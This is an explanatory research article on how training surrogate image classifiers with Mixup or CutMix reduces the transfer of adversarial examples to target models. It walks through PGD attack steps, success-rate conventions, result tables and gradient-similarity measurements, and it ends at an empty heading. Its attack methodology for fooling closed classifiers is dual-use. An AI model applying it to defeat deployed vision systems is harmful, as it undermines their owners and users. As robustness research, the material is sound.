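# Mixup and CutMix training of surrogate models and the loss of adversarial transfer

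## What are Mixup and CutMix surrogates, and how is adversarial transfer measured?

An image classifier, nowadays nearly always a neural network, scores an image for each class on a fixed list and picks the class with the highest score. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, to make the classifier pick the wrong class. An alteration, or perturbation, that an attacker computes on one classifier will often fool another that the attacker cannot inspect. Researchers call this adversarial transfer.

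Transfer lets an attacker attack closed systems. The attacker trains their own model, the surrogate, crafts perturbed images on it, and submits them to the target, the separately trained model they want to fool. Yang, Xiao and Yu (2022), in *Boosting the Adversarial Transferability of Surrogate Models with Dark Knowledge*, divide this process into training, generating and attacking stages, and point out that most research has gone into the generating stage. Mixup and CutMix affect the training stage. They are two popular ways of training a network on mixtures of images, and they usually make it more accurate on ordinary photographs. But perturbations crafted on such a network fool other models less often than those crafted on a standard surrogate, which is trained on unmixed images with a single correct label each.

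### Adversarial examples and perturbation budgets

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the usual formal definition of an adversarial example. For an image x that the classifier correctly puts in class c, an altered image z is an adversarial example if the classifier scores a class other than c highest for z, the distance between z and x is at most ε, and every pixel value in z is within the permitted range.

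The perturbation budget, ε, limits the distance between the original and perturbed images. Most of this literature measures that distance as the largest change to any single pixel value (the ℓ∞ norm). Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets every value in the image move up or down by as many as eight levels. The two main sets of controlled measurements on mixed-image surrogates come from *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023), which tested budgets of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255, and from Yang and colleagues, who mostly used 16/255.

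An untargeted attack succeeds if the target model misclassifies the image. A targeted attack is much harder because the model must predict a specific wrong class that the attacker chose in advance. Zhang and colleagues crafted perturbations on a standard surrogate for CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset of 32-by-32-pixel photographs. Against a target with a different architecture (ResNet50) and with a perturbation budget of 8/255, the untargeted attack succeeded 79.9% of the time and the targeted attack 39.4%.

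### Projected gradient descent

To craft a perturbation, the attacker searches within the budget for the image on which the surrogate's loss is highest. The loss is the quantity that training minimizes, usually the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct class. The derivative of the loss with respect to the pixels is the input gradient, and its sign at each pixel shows whether brightening that pixel slightly would raise or lower the loss.

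Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses this information repeatedly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for it as the standard gradient-based attack. It runs as follows:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current image.
3. Move every pixel by a small step α, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative.
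4. Pull back any pixel that has left the budget or the valid range.
5. Return to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds.

*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) gives the update in one line, where t counts the rounds, ℓ is the loss, y is the true label and Π stands for the pulling back in step 4:

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇ℓ(x(t), y)) ]

Suppose a pixel starts at 100, with a budget of 8 and a step of 2. Four upward steps take it to 108, and a fifth leaves it there. If the gradient at that pixel then changes sign, the pixel moves back down. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the chosen wrong class and steps down the gradient instead of up. An older method, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), uses the whole budget in one step, which works less well where the gradient changes along the way.

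Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This conjecture concerns only the model on which the attack runs. In a transfer attack that model is the surrogate, and the image with the highest loss on it may not be the one that transfers best. Attack settings also vary between studies. Yang and colleagues ran 10 rounds for untargeted attacks and 200 for targeted ones, using refinements of the gradient-sign method. Zhang and colleagues don't state how many rounds their PGD attacks used, but they released their code.

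Croce and Hein built AutoAttack because badly tuned PGD had made many weak defences look strong. It sets PGD's step sizes automatically and runs PGD with two loss functions, the second of which does not depend on the scale of the model's scores. It combines these two versions of PGD with FAB, another gradient-based attack, and Square Attack, which queries the model without using gradients. In transfer experiments, the attacker runs all four attacks on the surrogate, mainly to check that a result is not specific to PGD.

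### Which images count

The transfer success rate is the share of perturbed images crafted on the surrogate that fool the target. Studies differ in which images they count.

*Admix* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2021) reports the target's error rate on the perturbed images. *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems* (2020), which studies sensor readings, likewise divides successes by all samples. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) counts only images that the target classified correctly before the attack, which excludes errors it would have made anyway. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) counts only examples that already fool the surrogate. Zhang and colleagues use the strictest of these definitions, which requires both models to classify the clean image correctly and the perturbed one incorrectly.

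A hypothetical example shows how far these can differ. An attacker perturbs 1,000 images. The target model misclassifies 50 of them both before and after the attack, and the attack makes it misclassify another 380 that it had classified correctly.

- Over all images, the rate is 430 out of 1,000, or 43%.
- Over the images that the target first got right, it is 380 out of 950, or 40%.
- Suppose the perturbations fool the surrogate on 800 images, and the target is wrong on 400 of those. Over the images that fool the surrogate, the rate is 50%.

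Neither of the two main studies fully specifies which images it counts. Zhang and colleagues define a transfer for a single image but do not say how they selected the images behind their tables. Yang and colleagues used 1,000 random CIFAR-10 images and a standard set of 1,000 images from ImageNet (a much larger dataset with 1,000 classes), but do not mention excluding misclassified images. This probably has little effect on comparisons between surrogates, because a target makes the same errors on clean images whichever surrogate the attacker uses. With a target that is 95% accurate, the first two conventions can differ by at most five percentage points. The difference matters most when transfer rates are low, since a reported rate of 6% could consist largely of errors the target makes without any attack. Counting only images that fool the surrogate would be a bigger problem, because the set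 of images would then change with the surrogate being tested.

Even with an agreed rule, measured transfer depends on which images are used. *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (2021) scored each image by how many of 42 model-to-model scenarios its adversarial examples transferred in. A fair comparison of surrogates therefore uses the same images for each one. It also uses the same target, because some targets are harder to fool. *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* (2023) measures success as a function of perturbation size to try to separate a surrogate's usefulness from the target's own robustness. Results at a single perturbation size cannot separate the two, so they are better evidence about different surrogates against one target than about different targets.

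### Training on mixed images

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, a different team from the 2023 group, proposed training a network on weighted averages of two images. Let x and x′ be two training images, and let y and y′ be their one-hot labels, which are lists with a 1 for the correct class and 0 everywhere else. Mixup draws a weight λ between 0 and 1 and produces

x̃ = λx + (1 − λ)x′  
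ỹ = λy + (1 − λ)y′

Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, kept the label formula and changed the image formula to

x̃ = M ⊙ x + (1 − M) ⊙ x′

Here M is a mask that is 0 inside a randomly placed rectangle and 1 outside it, and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The new image is x with a rectangle of x′ pasted in. For an image of width W and height H, the rectangle is W√(1 − λ) wide and H√(1 − λ) high, so it covers a fraction 1 − λ of the image, equal to the weight of the second label.

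If x is a photograph of a cat, x′ is a photograph of a dog, and λ = 0.7, Mixup blends each pixel using 70% of its value in the cat picture and 30% of its value in the dog picture. A pixel with values 200 and 100 becomes 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 100 = 170, and the whole image looks like a faint dog laid over a cat. CutMix leaves the pixel at 200 if it is outside the rectangle and changes it to 100 if it is inside. On a 32-by-32 image, each side of the rectangle is 32 × √0.3, or about 17.5 pixels. With either method, the label becomes 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog.

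The weight λ comes from a Beta(α, α) distribution, which covers the interval from 0 to 1 and is symmetric about one half. With α = 1, every weight is equally likely. As α approaches 0, the weights concentrate near 0 and 1, so nearly every mixture is almost entirely one image and the method approaches ordinary training. A large α concentrates the weights near one half, so most mixtures are nearly even blends.

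The mixing probability p is a separate setting that controls the chance that a given training sample is mixed at all. In their 2023 study, Zhang and colleagues drew λ from Beta(1, 1) throughout and varied the strength of the augmentation by setting p to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. For ImageNet, Mixup's inventors found that α values between 0.1 and 0.4 helped and large values made the network underfit, so a typical ImageNet Mixup model may have been trained on gentler blends than the surrogates in the transfer experiments.

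People use both methods because they improve accuracy while adding almost no computation. Zhang and colleagues presented Mixup as a remedy for networks that memorise their training data and behave erratically just outside it. Training on blends pushes the network towards predictions that change linearly from one example to another. Mixup reduced the error of an 18-layer network from 5.6% to 4.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 25.6% to 21.1% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. When the researchers replaced 20% of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones, the best test error was 5.9% with Mixup and 12.7% without it.

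Yun and colleagues argued that Cutout wastes pixels by blanking out part of each training image, and that Mixup's blends look unnatural and seem to confuse the network about where an object is. CutMix instead replaces part of each image with a patch from another training image, which makes use of every pixel and still forces the network to recognise objects from partial views. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the error was 23.68% for ordinary training, 22.58% for Mixup and 21.40% for CutMix.

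The surrogates in the 2023 transfer study by Zhang and colleagues also show accuracy gains. On CIFAR-10, the study reports a test accuracy of 94.40% for the standard surrogate, 96.13% for Mixup and 95.93% for CutMix, both at a mixing probability of 0.9. An attacker who chose a surrogate by its accuracy would pick one trained with Mixup or CutMix.

Mixup and CutMix mix images while the surrogate is being trained, which changes its weights. An attacker can instead mix other images into the input while crafting the perturbation, which leaves the weights unchanged. Wang and colleagues do this in Admix to increase transfer. Admix adds a small portion of an image from another class and keeps the original label, whereas Mixup blends the labels along with the images. Because Admix does not train the surrogate on mixed images, its results do not show how such training affects transfer.

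### Input gradients, similarity and smoothness

Since PGD follows the surrogate's input gradient, explanations of transfer tend to begin there. For an image with only two pixels, x₁ and x₂, the input gradient is a pair of numbers:

∇ℓ = (∂ℓ/∂x₁, ∂ℓ/∂x₂)

If the gradient on the surrogate is (3, 4), brightening the first pixel by a tiny amount raises the loss by three times that amount, and brightening the second raises it by four times. The gradient's length is √(3² + 4²) = 5.

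Gradient similarity compares the directions of two such gradients on the same image. If g is the surrogate's gradient and h the target's, it is the cosine of the angle between them:

S = (g · h) / (‖g‖ ‖h‖)

With g = (3, 4) and h = (4, 3), the similarity is (12 + 12)/(5 × 5) = 0.96. A short step of length s along g raises the target's loss by about 4.8s, which is 96% of the 5s that the steepest step of that length would give, and the attacker needs no access to the target to take it. With h = (4, −3), the similarity is 0, and the same step barely changes the target's loss.

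Measured similarities are far lower than 0.96. In the 2023 study, Zhang and colleagues found an average of 0.141 between ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 models of two different architectures. That is still well above chance. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about 0.02, positive or negative.

Smoothness concerns how quickly the gradient changes as the image moves. The Hessian, ∇²ℓ, is the table of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels, and its dominant eigenvalue measures the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. Zhang and colleagues average this eigenvalue over the data:

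σ = average over images of λmax(∇²ℓ)

A smaller σ means a smoother model, which is easy to read the wrong way round. (λmax is the standard symbol for this eigenvalue and has nothing to do with the mixing weight.)

In the two-pixel case, suppose the Hessian is diagonal with entries 2 and 0.5, so its dominant eigenvalue is 2. Moving the first pixel by 0.5 changes the first component of the gradient by 2 × 0.5 = 1, taking the gradient from (3, 4) to (4, 4). The cosine between the old and new directions is 0.99, so the direction at the starting image is still nearly right. If the dominant eigenvalue were 20, the same move would take the gradient to (13, 4), and the cosine would drop to 0.81. On a rough surrogate, the direction that PGD finds can therefore depend heavily on the exact point where it computes the gradient, and this can have a greater effect with a larger budget because PGD can move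 further from the starting image.

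## How much transfer is lost when the surrogate is trained on mixed images?

Zhang and colleagues (2023) changed only how they trained the surrogate, keeping the attack and targets fixed. On CIFAR-10, using PGD with a budget of 8/255, images perturbed on a standard surrogate fooled a ResNet50 target 79.9% of the time. With surrogates trained at a mixing probability of 0.9, the rate was 31.3% for Mixup and 19.5% for CutMix. Yang and colleagues found a much smaller loss on ImageNet, where the average rate fell from 60.4% to 53.5% for Mixup and 52.0% for CutMix.

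### The CIFAR-10 and ImageNette results

For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues used a ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, as the surrogate and trained it from scratch for 200 epochs (passes through the training images). For ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, they took ResNet50 networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them for 50 epochs, so they controlled the mixing only during fine-tuning. They trained three surrogates per setting, each from a different random seed, and averaged the results.

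Each dataset had four targets, all of them convolutional networks with a different architecture from the surrogate and all trained on unmixed images. The CIFAR-10 targets were ResNet50, VGG16, InceptionV3 and DenseNet121. The ImageNette targets were VGG16, DenseNet121, MobileNetV2 and Xception. The surrogates covered five mixing probabilities, but the PGD results include only the lowest, 0.1, and the highest, 0.9. (Success at 0.5, which the study gives only for AutoAttack, lies in between.)

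The table shows one target per dataset. It also includes Cutout, which blanks out a patch of each training image and leaves the label unchanged.

| Surrogate | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | CIFAR-10 untargeted | CIFAR-10 targeted | ImageNette test accuracy | ImageNette untargeted | ImageNette targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.40 | 79.9 | 39.4 | 96.74 | 61.7 | 33.6 |
| Mixup, 0.1 | 95.04 | 57.1 | 17.0 | 97.10 | 43.9 | 15.7 |
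| Mixup, 0.9 | 96.13 | 31.3 | 6.1 | 97.58 | 29.3 | 3.8 |
| CutMix, 0.1 | 95.45 | 46.4 | 10.7 | 97.10 | 35.8 | 6.5 |
| CutMix, 0.9 | 95.93 | 19.5 | 2.8 | 97.73 | 19.3 | 2.3 |
| Cutout, smallest patches | 95.09 | 78.7 | 35.8 | 96.94 | 61.8 | 31.0 |
| Cutout, largest patches | 95.79 | 63.9 | 17.4 | 96.97 | 56.4 | 28.3 |

*All figures are percentages. The CIFAR-10 transfer rates are for a ResNet50 target at 8/255, and the ImageNette rates are for a VGG16 target at 16/255. Transfer rates are averages over three seeds; accuracies come from a single seed.*

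ResNet50 is a fairly typical target. Averaged over all four CIFAR-10 targets at 8/255, untargeted success was 81.1% for the standard surrogate, 59.9% and 33.5% for Mixup at the two mixing probabilities, and 48.1% and 19.1% for CutMix. Across both datasets, all targets and budgets, and both kinds of attack, all 192 PGD results for Mixup and CutMix surrogates are lower than the matching results for the standard surrogate. CutMix also did worse than Mixup at the same mixing probability in 94 of 96 comparisons, and the two exceptions involve success rates below 1%.

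Even a small amount of mixing greatly reduces transfer. At a mixing probability of 0.1, a typical CIFAR-10 image is unmixed in about 180 of the 200 epochs, yet the success rate against ResNet50 fell by 22.8 percentage points with Mixup and 33.5 with CutMix. Raising the probability from 0.1 to 0.9 lowered it by a similar amount again, 25.8 points with Mixup and 26.9 with CutMix.

A larger perturbation budget raises every surrogate's success rate but only partly makes up for the transfer lost to mixing. At 16/255, the Mixup surrogate with a mixing probability of 0.9 averaged 54.1% over the four CIFAR-10 targets, while the standard surrogate got 55.2% at 4/255. The corresponding CutMix surrogate averaged 30.4% at 16/255 and did worse against every target than the standard surrogate did at 4/255.

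Targeted attacks lost a larger share of their successes than untargeted ones. Against ResNet50 at 8/255, Mixup at 0.9 removed 61% of the untargeted successes and 85% of the targeted ones. CutMix removed 76% and 93%. A perturbation that is only roughly right for the target may still push the image into some wrong class, but it is much less likely to reach the chosen one.

The same pattern appears on ImageNette, even though those surrogates began as ordinary ImageNet networks. Averaged over the four targets at 16/255, the success rate of untargeted attacks fell from 59.1% to 25.4% with Mixup at 0.9 and to 16.6% with CutMix. The results at 4/255 are less informative because the success rates are so low that they may consist largely of the targets' ordinary errors. The standard surrogate fooled the targets only 7.6% to 17.5% of the time, and the CutMix surrogate at 0.9 fooled them 4.2% to 6.3%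 of the time.

### Cutout as a comparison

Cutout hides part of the training image, as CutMix does, but pastes nothing in its place. It therefore gives an idea of how much of the transfer lost with CutMix comes from training on partial views.

Cutout with small patches barely reduced transfer. Zhang and colleagues set a maximum patch size and let the actual size vary below it. With a maximum of 8 by 8 pixels on CIFAR-10, the success rate against ResNet50 was 78.7%, compared with 79.9% for the standard surrogate. The error bars were 2.4 and 3.4 points, so the difference could be noise. Against VGG16 at 16/255, the Cutout surrogate did slightly better than the standard one, with 91.8% compared with 90.6%.

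Hiding large patches reduced transfer on CIFAR-10. With patches of up to 24 by 24 pixels, or 56% of the image, success against ResNet50 dropped by 16 points to 63.9%. On ImageNette, the largest patches, which covered up to about half of the image, reduced success against VGG16 by only 5.3 points.

Cutout still harms transfer much less than CutMix does. At a mixing probability of 0.1, CutMix replaces at most about 5% of all the pixels the surrogate sees in training, because it alters one image in ten and replaces half of that image on average. Cutout with the largest patches probably hides several times as much. Yet attacks on ResNet50 succeeded 46.4% of the time with the CutMix surrogate and 63.9% of the time with the Cutout surrogate. Most of the damage from CutMix must therefore come from the pasted content, the mixed label, or the two together, rather than from hiding pixels. Cutout has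 neither, so this comparison cannot separate their effects.

### Clean accuracy is a poor guide

Mixup and CutMix made the surrogates more accurate in every case in the table. At a mixing probability of 0.9, Mixup reduced the standard surrogate's error rate by 31% on CIFAR-10, and CutMix reduced it by 30% on ImageNette. Each accuracy comes from a single seed, so differences of 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points mean little, but gains of one to two points are less likely to be due to chance.

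Higher accuracy alone does not explain the loss. On CIFAR-10, Cutout with the largest patches reached 95.79% accuracy and a 63.9% success rate against ResNet50, while CutMix at 0.9 reached 95.93% accuracy but only a 19.5% success rate. The accuracies were even closer for Cutout with the smallest patches (95.09%) and Mixup at 0.1 (95.04%), but their success rates were 78.7% and 57.1%. Other training methods raised transfer, whether accuracy rose or fell. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly, raised accuracy to 95.20% and transfer to 97.5%. A penalty on the size of the input gradient lowered accuracy to 92.76% but raised transfer to 96.0%.

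Zhang and colleagues also calculated the correlation between test accuracy and transfer success across their surrogates, separately for each target and budget. The 24 coefficients range from −0.26 to 0.29, so accuracy accounts for at most about 8% of the variation in each case. But all of these surrogates were good classifiers, and the CIFAR-10 surrogates in the main results have test accuracies between 92.7% and 96.1%. A correlation would surely appear over a wider range, since a network that has learned nothing about the images is useless as a surrogate. Among networks that already work well, choosing the most accurate one gives an attacker almost no advantage, and it is a mistake if that network was trained with Mixup or CutMix.

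This seems to conflict with Wang and Farnia, in *On the Role of Generalization in Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2023), who argue that a surrogate which generalizes better produces perturbations that transfer better. By generalization they mean a small gap between performance on the training images and on new ones. They treat a transfer attack as a game in which the attacker first fixes a rule δ for perturbing images, and the defender then picks the classifier f that copes best with it. The transferability of the rule is the average loss that this best classifier still suffers:

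L(δ) = min over f of E[ ℓ(f(x + δ(x, y)), y) ]

An attacker can estimate L only on a finite set of training images. Wang and Farnia proved a bound on how far that estimate can differ from the value over all images. The bound is tighter when the surrogate's weight matrices can stretch an input less, so they concluded that restricting this stretching should help transfer. Their experiments supported this, and stopping training early also improved transfer.

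The theorem limits the difference between an attack's performance on training images and on new images. It does not directly predict which surrogate will transfer best, because an attack that works equally badly on both sets of images has no difference. The experiments are better evidence for the claim, but they concern small weights and early stopping, neither of which involves mixing images.

In their reply, Zhang and colleagues point to Mixup and CutMix as counterexamples to the claim that better generalization improves transfer. On CIFAR-10, the gap between training and test accuracy was 5.60 points for the standard surrogate, 3.87 for Mixup at 0.9 and 4.06 for CutMix at 0.9. These last two surrogates had the smallest gaps in the study but transferred worst. Zhang and colleagues also offer another explanation for Wang and Farnia's result. Keeping the weight matrices small limits how fast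 the network's output can change as the image changes, which makes the surrogate smoother. This smoothness may explain the improved transfer, with better generalization as a side effect.

This reply is convincing for CIFAR-10. It is weaker for ImageNette because the gaps there are as low as −15.27 points, meaning that the CutMix surrogate did far worse on its training images than on its test images. The training accuracy probably includes mixed images, which are harder to classify. If so, those gaps are a poor measure of generalization.

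Part of the disagreement comes from an analogy that is easy to misread. *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2024) describes the common view that a perturbation which transfers to new models is like a model which generalizes to new data. The perturbation corresponds to the trained model, and the surrogates correspond to the training data. The analogy therefore suggests attacking more surrogates, or more varied ones, just as one would collect more data. It does not imply that each surrogate should itself generalize well to new images.

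Other results also suggest that a good classifier is not necessarily a good surrogate. Wang and Farnia cite conflicting earlier findings. Wu and colleagues (2018) saw transfer rise with clean accuracy, while Gubri and colleagues (2022) found that the most accurate surrogate was not the best one. In *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020), attacks on surrogates whose training had stopped early beat the previous best method by seven to ten percentage points. Early stopping usually lowers test accuracy but also narrows the gap, so this result fits Wang and Farnia's claim about the gap and counts against choosing surrogates by accuracy.

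*Defense That Attacks* (2025) compared standard ImageNet surrogates with adversarially trained ones, which learn from perturbed images, usually at some loss of clean accuracy. Using 2,000 images and a budget of 16, it found that attacks made with the adversarially trained surrogates did more damage to both standard and adversarially trained targets.

### The smaller loss on ImageNet

Yang and colleagues mainly studied a method in which an already trained network labels the mixed images. As a check, they also trained ResNet18 surrogates on ImageNet with ordinary Cutout, Mixup and CutMix. To their surprise, adversarial examples from all three transferred worse than those from the standard surrogate.

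The attacks targeted nine publicly available networks. Three were ordinary Inception-type networks, and the other six had some defence. Of those six, three were adversarially trained and three cleaned up or altered the image before classifying it.

| Surrogate | Three ordinary targets | Six defended targets | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.5% | 53.4% | 60.4% |
| Cutout | 72.9% | 51.2% | 58.4% |
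| Mixup | 70.8% | 44.9% | 53.5% |
| CutMix | 66.1% | 44.9% | 52.0% |

Mixup reduced transfer by 3.7 points against the ordinary targets and 8.5 against the defended ones. CutMix reduced it by about the same amount against both. The largest single drop was 12.4 points, for Mixup against one of the defended targets. Cutout again reduced transfer the least.

In relative terms, Mixup removed 11% of the successes and CutMix 14%. In the ImageNette results at the same budget, the figures at a mixing probability of 0.9 were 57% and 72%. The two studies differ in many ways at once:

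| | Zhang and colleagues, ImageNette | Yang and colleagues, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 10 | 1,000 |
| Surrogate | ResNet50, fine-tuned | ResNet18, trained on ImageNet by a standard recipe |
| Mixing weight λ | Uniform between 0 and 1 | Uniform between 0 and 1 |
| Mixing probability | 0.1 to 0.9 | None given, so presumably every image |
| Attack | PGD | TI-DI-MI-TG, 10 rounds |
| Budget | 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255 | 16/255 |
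| Targets | Four ordinary networks | Three ordinary and six defended networks |
| Surrogates per setting | Three | One, as far as the paper reports |

Some of these differences can be ruled out as the explanation. The images come from the same source, and the large losses on ImageNette also appear at a perturbation limit of 16/255. Weaker mixing by Yang and colleagues is an unlikely explanation, because they seem to have mixed at least as many images, with weights from the same distribution. The defended targets don't explain it either, since Mixup reduced transfer less against ordinary targets than against defended ones, and CutMix reduced it about equally against both.

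The attack is a stronger candidate. TI-DI-MI-TG is a version of the gradient-sign method that helps perturbations transfer by carrying momentum from one round to the next, randomly transforming the image before computing the gradient, and smoothing the gradient with a 7-by-7 filter. Against Inception-v3, the standard ResNet18 surrogate succeeded 47.3% of the time with FGSM and 81.7% with TI-DI-MI-TG. If these additions also compensate for some of what mixing does to the surrogate, the loss would look smaller than it does with PGD. Yang and colleagues tested the ordinary Mixup and CutMix surrogates with this attack only, so their results can't show whether that happens.

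Training could also matter. The CIFAR-10 surrogates fit their training images almost perfectly, and Yang and colleagues show that a standard CIFAR-10 network's outputs are very close to one-hot for nearly all of its training images. They note that the outputs are less extreme on ImageNet, so mixed labels may change an ImageNet network less. This is a guess, and testing it would require running the same attack on surrogates trained for each dataset.

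Another uncertainty about the ImageNet result is that Yang and colleagues do not report the clean accuracy of these surrogates. Their uniform weights mix images more evenly than the settings that Mixup's inventors found helpful on ImageNet, and a ResNet18 is a small network for that dataset. The Mixup surrogate may therefore have been no more accurate than the standard one, in which case underfitting could explain some of its loss of transfer. The evidence that mixing improves accuracy but worsens transfer therefore comes from CIFAR-10 and ImageNette.

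### Seeds and architectures

Three seeds per setting are enough to show that the main losses on CIFAR-10 are not accidents of a single training run. Against ResNet50 at 8/255, the error bars are 3.4 points for the standard surrogate and 3.6 for Mixup at 0.1, while the gap between the two is 22.8 points. The gaps at 0.9 are about twice as large. Zhang and colleagues do not say whether the error bars are standard deviations, but these gaps would remain clear under any usual definition. Three seeds are not enough to establish effects of two or three points, such as those of mild Cutout.

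Yang and colleagues give no error bars. With 1,000 test images, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points from the choice of images alone, and differences between training runs add to that. All nine targets show a loss for each of the three methods, but the nine results for a method are not independent, because every target was tested on the same perturbed images from the same surrogate. The average losses of 6.9 points for Mixup and 8.4 for CutMix are probably real, but Cutout's loss of 2.0 points may not be.

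Averages over seeds also don't show whether different surrogates succeed on the same images. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) tests this with two surrogates that differ only in their random weights. It crafts 10,000 perturbed images on each with matching attack settings, then checks image by image whether the two surrogates' versions have the same outcome on 100 targets. Repeating this test with a standard and a Mixup surrogate would show whether mixing stops a few kinds of image from transferring or weakens the attack on all of them.

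These comparisons cover few architectures, and more seeds would not make up for that. Every Mixup and CutMix surrogate in them is a ResNet-18 or a ResNet-50, and each dataset has only one of the two, so we can't tell how much of the difference between datasets comes from the network. The target models are more varied, but those in Zhang and colleagues' main results are all convolutional networks.

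*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review and benchmark of transfer attacks, recommends testing on a diverse set of convolutional networks, vision transformers (which process an image as a sequence of patches) and defences. In its own tests, a basic attack that used four convolutional networks as surrogates fooled those four at least 99% of the time, but its success rate against four other models, all transformers or hybrids of the two designs, ranged from 32.2% to 67.5%.

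## Do mixed-image surrogates have gradients that point away from the target's?

Training a surrogate on mixed images turns its input gradient further from that of a standard target, until the two are nearly perpendicular. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.141 between the gradients of a standard ResNet18 surrogate and a standard VGG16 target. The cosine fell to 0.035 when the surrogate was trained with Mixup and to 0.036 with CutMix. As angles, these are about 82 degrees for the standard surrogate and 88 degrees for the other two.

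A drop of three quarters is big enough to explain much of the transfer that Mixup loses. It can't be the whole explanation, because CutMix surrogates transfer worse than Mixup surrogates despite having almost the same cosine.

### Why mixing might turn the gradient

The proposed explanation comes from work on adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues found that as the training perturbations grew, the trained network's gradients became less similar to those of standard targets. They suspected that the perturbed images lie outside the thin region of pixel space that natural photographs occupy, so the network learns from a different distribution than the target did. In their slides, they call this an intuitive hypothesis and acknowledge that they have no theoretical explanation for the drop.

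Let D be the original distribution of images and labels, and let D′ be a changed one. The target and one surrogate are trained on D, and a second surrogate is trained on D′. If D and D′ are far enough apart, the second surrogate is likely to have a lower average gradient similarity to the target than the first. Intuitively, the pixel changes that raise the loss should be more similar for two networks trained on the same data.

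The hypothesis does not specify how to measure the distance between D and D′, so it predicts only the direction of the change in similarity, not its size. It is also hard to refute, because if a method leaves similarity intact, anyone could say that its shift from D to D′ was too small.

Mixup and CutMix change both the images and the labels. For comparison, the study includes Cutout, which changes only the images, and label smoothing, which changes only the labels. Label smoothing takes a fixed share of each label from the correct class and divides it equally among the wrong classes. Similarity fell much less with Cutout than with the three methods that change labels, so Zhang and colleagues suggest that changing labels does more harm than changing pixels.

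They do not propose a mechanism for this, but the formula for the gradient suggests one. If z is a class's raw score and p its probability, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss for an image of class y is

∇ℓ = Σ over k ≠ y of p_k (∇z_k − ∇z_y)

Each term of the gradient points from the correct class towards one wrong class, weighted by the probability the network gives that wrong class. Training labels affect these probabilities directly. Suppose a standard network gives a cat photograph a 0.9% chance of being a dog and a 0.1% chance of being a truck, while a network trained on softened labels gives each 5%. If the dog and truck directions are perpendicular and equally long, the first gradient is proportional to (9, 1) and the second to (1, 1). The cosine between them is 10/(√82 × √2), or about 0.78, although both networks use the same pixels to tell the classes apart.

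Label smoothing trains a network towards such even shares. Mixup and CutMix may have a similar effect, because the second image in a mixture can come from any class. In this example the effect is too small to reduce the cosine by three quarters, so the mixed surrogates have probably also learned to use different pixels.

### The measured similarities

The table gives the gradient cosine similarity between several kinds of ResNet18 surrogate and a standard VGG16 target, along with each surrogate's untargeted attack success against VGG16 using PGD at 8/255. The study does not state which augmentation strength the cosines are for. The table includes success rates for both the weakest and strongest settings where the study reports them.

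| Surrogate | Cosine with VGG16 | Success against VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.141 | 71.4% |
| Cutout | 0.103 | 71.9% to 53.1% |
| Label smoothing | 0.047 | 44.8% to 46.8% |
| CutMix | 0.036 | 37.6% to 15.7% |
| Mixup | 0.035 | 49.1% to 27.6% |
| Input gradient penalty | 0.139 | 93.2% |
| SAM | 0.196 | 94.1% |
| SAM with a penalty on score gradients | 0.219 | 96.6% |

The methods with the lowest cosines transfer worst and those with the highest transfer best, but this broad pattern has two clear exceptions. The input gradient penalty left the cosine almost unchanged but raised success by 22 points. Mixup and CutMix have nearly equal cosines, but CutMix does 11 or 12 points worse at the same mixing probability.

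Zhang and colleagues also plotted gradient similarity to several targets at all five mixing probabilities, with three seeds each. They call the drop large for Mixup and CutMix on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, but they do not tabulate the values or discuss whether similarity falls steadily as the mixing probability rises from 0.1 to 0.9. Transfer keeps falling over that range, so a matching decline in cosine similarity would be better evidence than a single drop.

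The ImageNette surrogates had already learned the same ten classes from unmixed photographs, but fifty epochs of fine-tuning with Mixup or CutMix still changed the direction of their gradients substantially. Cutout left their gradient similarity to the target about the same, and the study suggests that hiding some pixels is not enough to make a network lose what it has learned.

The evidence that labels matter more than pixels is limited. The slides by Zhang and colleagues rank Cutout as the least damaging to similarity, followed by Mixup and CutMix, which tie, and then label smoothing. Against VGG16, however, label smoothing lowered the cosine by 0.094, slightly less than either form of mixing. The claim therefore depends mostly on Cutout doing little harm. But there is no common scale for comparing hiding a quarter of an image with moving a quarter of its label, so Cutout may have been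 the milder treatment. Separating the effects of labels and pixels would take experiments that change the labels of mixed images while keeping the images the same.

### What a smaller cosine costs the attacker

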